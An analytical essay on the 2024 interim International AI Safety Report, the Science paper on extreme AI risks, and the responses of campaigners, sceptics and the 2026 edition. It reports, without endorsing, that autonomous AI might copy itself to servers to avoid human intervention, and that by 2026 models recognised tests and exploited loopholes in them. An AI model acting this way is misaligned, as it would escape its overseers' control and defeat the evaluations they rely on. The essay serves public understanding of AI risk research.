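The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Ima Bello represented in Seoul, supported the report but wanted governments to go well beyond it. On 20 May 2024, three days after the launch, Bello (2024), in *Statement in the run-up to the Seoul AI Safety Summit*, urged the summit to make use of "the independently-led International AI Safety Report and its iterations". She also asked for compatible binding guardrails, credible outside evaluations of advanced models, and jointly agreed risk thresholds. Her main request was for the AI safety institutes to formalise their cooperation and appoint a coordinator, as a step towards an international agency for AI. She did not complain about the report's contents, and the rules she wanted were outside Bengio's job, which covered only the science.

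On the same day, the journal Science published a much more detailed argument for rules, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). The paper argued that society was doing far too little to prepare for the progress many experts expected. Six of its 25 authors had also worked on the interim report: Bengio; Sören Mindermann, the report's scientific coordinator; and the senior advisers Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang.

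They started from the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical fields within the current decade or the next. Companies were also trying to make their systems autonomous. Such a system might pursue a goal nobody intended, because the training reward rarely captures everything its developers want and the training data never cover every situation. If it were capable enough, it could win people's trust, acquire money, and copy itself to servers around the world to avoid human intervention. People might also hand over control themselves, since a company or army that kept paying humans to check its AI's decisions could lose out to rivals that did not. At worst, the authors wrote, this could end in human extinction.

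Their main proposals were:

- Companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.
- Outside auditors should have full access to the most advanced models from the start of development.
- Developers should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, using a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, as the aviation industry does. They should also be liable for harm that they could have foreseen and prevented.
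- Governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if worrying abilities appear.

Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities, and would relax if progress slowed. Governments could therefore agree on the rules without first agreeing on a forecast.

The press reported on the two documents together. The Star's *World leaders must 'get serious' about AI and its risk*, an agency story in a Malaysian newspaper, opened with the Science paper and mentioned the interim report near the end. It quoted Russell as saying that sandwich shops faced more regulation than AI companies. The story presented one group of scientists demanding action and another that was uncertain, without mentioning that Bengio had led both. Bengio also discussed the Science paper in an online talk during the summit, according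 to The Millennium Project's *AI summit in Korea* (2024).

### Why Bengio put his name to both

Much of the science is the same in the interim report and the *Science* paper. In both, Bengio described tests for dangerous abilities as spot checks that can miss things. In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues concluded from this that regulators need large safety margins and that developers should carry the burden of proof. Bengio did not draw those conclusions in the interim report.

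The *Science* paper is also more alarming than the interim report, which the ban on policy advice does not explain. The paper warns that humanity may lose control of AI for good, while the report does not take a side. Both compare uncontrolled AI to self-spreading software, but the paper uses computer worms to show how hard it is to control software at all, whereas the report uses computer viruses to show that software can spread almost irreversibly without causing a catastrophe. Anyone who read both could reasonably conclude that Bengio was more worried than the report he chaired suggests.

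The report made no policy recommendations because governments had ruled them out when they commissioned it. Bengio wrote on his website that it made none "as requested", and the UK government's procedures defined the task as summarising the scientific literature on capabilities and risks. It seems likely that governments would have declined to take part without this condition, given that the United States and China both nominated experts, but the public documents do not confirm this.

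The report was cautious about extreme risks because its contributors disagreed. The 25 people who signed the Science paper did so because they shared a view, while the 75 who worked on the report included nominees of 30 governments and at least one prominent critic of the idea that AI threatens human survival. techUK was probably right to attribute the report's lack of confident conclusions to the lack of scientific consensus.

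The paper was not a reply to the report either, since an earlier version had been online since October 2023, before governments commissioned the report at the Bletchley summit. Bengio has continued to separate his roles as researcher and as chair of the report. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview about the latest edition, he spoke as a researcher and not as chair when he argued for an international agreement on AI.

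The lack of recommendations was therefore not a fault. But the commission did not forbid Bengio to describe existing policies and the evidence about them, and omitting these left a real gap. According to the executive summary, experts often disagreed about the risks because they expected society to take different steps against them, so policy was part of the scientific dispute. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came closer to filling the gap. It covered companies' safety frameworks, incident reporting, and the first laws to require such practices, and still recommended no particular policy.

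### Ireland's dissent

Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland was the only one of the 32 panel members whose objection was printed in the interim report. He found its general tone "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future of AI as open, but thought the language could leave readers believing that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then pay less attention to the report.

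The contents page gives his complaint little support. Cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control together take up about six of the 27 pages on risk, and jobs take up three. In the section on loss of control, the word "extinction" appears only in a quotation from a public statement, and Bengio pointed out that the statement did not explicitly mention loss of control. In both the summary and the conclusion, the report mentions the benefits of AI at or near the start and insists that nothing about AI's future is inevitable.

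Seoighe's point about the report's overall effect was better supported. The report describes many dangers and then spends 15 pages on technical remedies, almost all of which have serious limitations. It does not discuss laws or other policies. Bengio wrote that societies could choose a better future but gave few examples of how, so a reader could finish the report feeling rather helpless.

His second note shows that he wanted the report to be broader as well as more cheerful. He asked for later editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democracy and the supply of information, and to include the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce the risks. He also wanted them to cover human rights assessments, which examine, before a system is developed or deployed, how it might affect people's rights. He called their absence "a significant omission". The interim report did describe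 harms involving discrimination and privacy, but Seoighe was asking about a way to prevent them.

Seoighe and the safety advocates therefore wanted something similar on regulation, although he thought the report was too gloomy and they thought governments were too relaxed. A fair account of the policy options would have helped with both problems, and Bengio could have provided one without recommending any option.

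Seoighe's prediction about policymakers has not obviously come true. Most reporters led with the experts' uncertainty rather than doom, the ministers in Seoul promised to support further reports, and Ireland still had a nominee on the panel in 2026. He had less success with human rights, since the 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI and drops the separate treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues left these broader concerns to other assessments, including the new UN panel's.

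### Sceptics and campaigners

Little direct comment on the interim report has come to light from well-known sceptics of catastrophic risk or from campaigners. Some remarks that appear to be about the report are not. For example, Gilbert + Tobin's review quotes Yann LeCun, but his remarks are about the limits of language models in general.

Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist, was a sceptic and one of the report's senior advisers, though he does not seem to have reviewed it. Two months after its release, he and his colleague Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in AI as Normal Technology. The essay does not mention the report, but it provides a sceptic's standard to test the report against.

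Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Physicists can calculate the risk from asteroids because they understand how an asteroid's size relates to how often one strikes, but there is no comparable theory for AI. Estimates of the risk from AI are therefore guesses, and they vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%.

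The interim report does well by this standard. Bengio gave no probability for loss of control and warned that scientists' opinions could not replace research. Narayanan and Kapoor did not object to forecasting more measurable things, such as when AI will pass a particular test. The 2026 edition includes forecasts of AI's capabilities that its writers developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament.

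Kapoor did comment on the first full report, after leading its section on models that anyone can download. He said in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025) that "even laying out where experts disagree is quite helpful", because it shows where more research is needed. He also wanted people to judge AI by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what existing technology already makes possible. He gave the example of a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a language model provided information for making a biological weapon, all of which was already on Wikipedia. He was praising a later edition that he had contributed to, but the interim report had used the same test for biological weapons and had set out disagreements in much the same way.

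The safety campaigners' published comments from those weeks are mostly about the summit and the companies. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in issue *AI #65* of his newsletter, listed the summit among subjects to leave for later. The Center for AI Safety opened its newsletter with the companies' commitments. The Future of Life Institute (2024) told subscribers that its president, Max Tegmark, had accused big technology companies of diverting attention from existential risk, much as the tobacco industry had once delayed regulation. Tegmark was criticising the industry, so his remarks don't show what he thought of Bengio's work.

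### How the 2024 judgements have held up

The finding on cyber attacks went out of date fastest. In 2024 there was no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated attacks. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and state-associated groups were using general-purpose AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio told Transformer that AI's usefulness to hackers had grown far faster than the ability to detect and block such use. He cited a late 2025 attack in which a group allegedly backed by the Chinese state used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code.

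But the interim report was right that difficulty planning over many steps was holding the models back. Once AI agents could work reliably for longer, they also got better at hacking. The 2024 finding also concerned whether AI would help attackers more than defenders, which was still uncertain in February 2026.

On biological weapons, the interim report's finding of no clear current threat looks dated, because the 2026 edition describes systems that can give expert-level laboratory instructions. The safeguards that developers added in 2025 as a precaution point the same way, but they are weaker evidence than there is for cyber attacks, because the developers had not shown that the danger existed, only that they could not rule it out. It is also unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining materials would still hinder an attacker. The 2026 edition also assesses chemical weapons, which the interim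 report left out for lack of research.

The judgement on loss of control has lasted best, in that the 2026 edition repeats it, but the evidence behind it has changed. The interim report called it "only a hypothesised concern to date" that more capable systems might behave differently outside training, in coherent and harmful ways. The Science paper had warned that advanced AI might behave differently under evaluation. By 2026 models were recognising tests more often, and also exploiting loopholes in them. Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The models' behaviour in tests also weakens the reassurance itself, because researchers rely on such tests to judge what current systems can do.

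Evidence since May 2024 points to greater danger on all three risks. This favours the people who wanted more urgency over those who found the report too gloomy. It does not make the original findings wrong, since they described the systems of the time and came with warnings about later ones. Not every fear in the report has come true. Bengio had listed mass unemployment among the worst possible outcomes, but in February 2026 early evidence showed no effect on overall employment, although demand for early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing, appeared to be falling.

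The interim report was weakest in explaining how policymakers should interpret missing evidence. A minister could read that there was "no strong evidence" of a danger and decide to wait, even though in some cases hardly anyone had looked for it. The report partly addressed this by appealing to the precautionary principle, but only in a single sentence of the conclusion. The 2026 edition discusses the problem near the front, under the name "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the UN panel that Bengio co-chairs made a similar argument in July 2026, warning that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

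### The 2026 edition and the United States

The 2026 edition gives much more of its space to catastrophic risks. Its chapters on cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control fill 22 of the 52 pages on risk, or about two-fifths, compared with less than a quarter in 2024. Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the Science paper and is one of the best-known scientists to warn of extinction, joined as a senior adviser. Narayanan remained a senior adviser and Kapoor was among the writers, so the project still included sceptics as its focus narrowed.

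The United States is the only country from the 2024 panel missing from the 2026 edition's list of countries with panel members. Bengio confirmed to Time magazine that the US had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Department of Commerce, whose official Saif Khan had sat on the panel in 2024, did not respond to the magazine's questions.

The American government's reasons for refusing are unclear. It may have disliked the contents, or it may have been withdrawing from international projects in general, as it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. It had also changed direction on AI before the text was written. A year earlier, at the Paris summit, Vice President J.D. Vance had said that restricting AI's development would "paralyze" a very promising technology. Without an official explanation, the refusal is poor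 evidence that the report had said too much about catastrophic risk. The American companies Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did review the 2026 draft.
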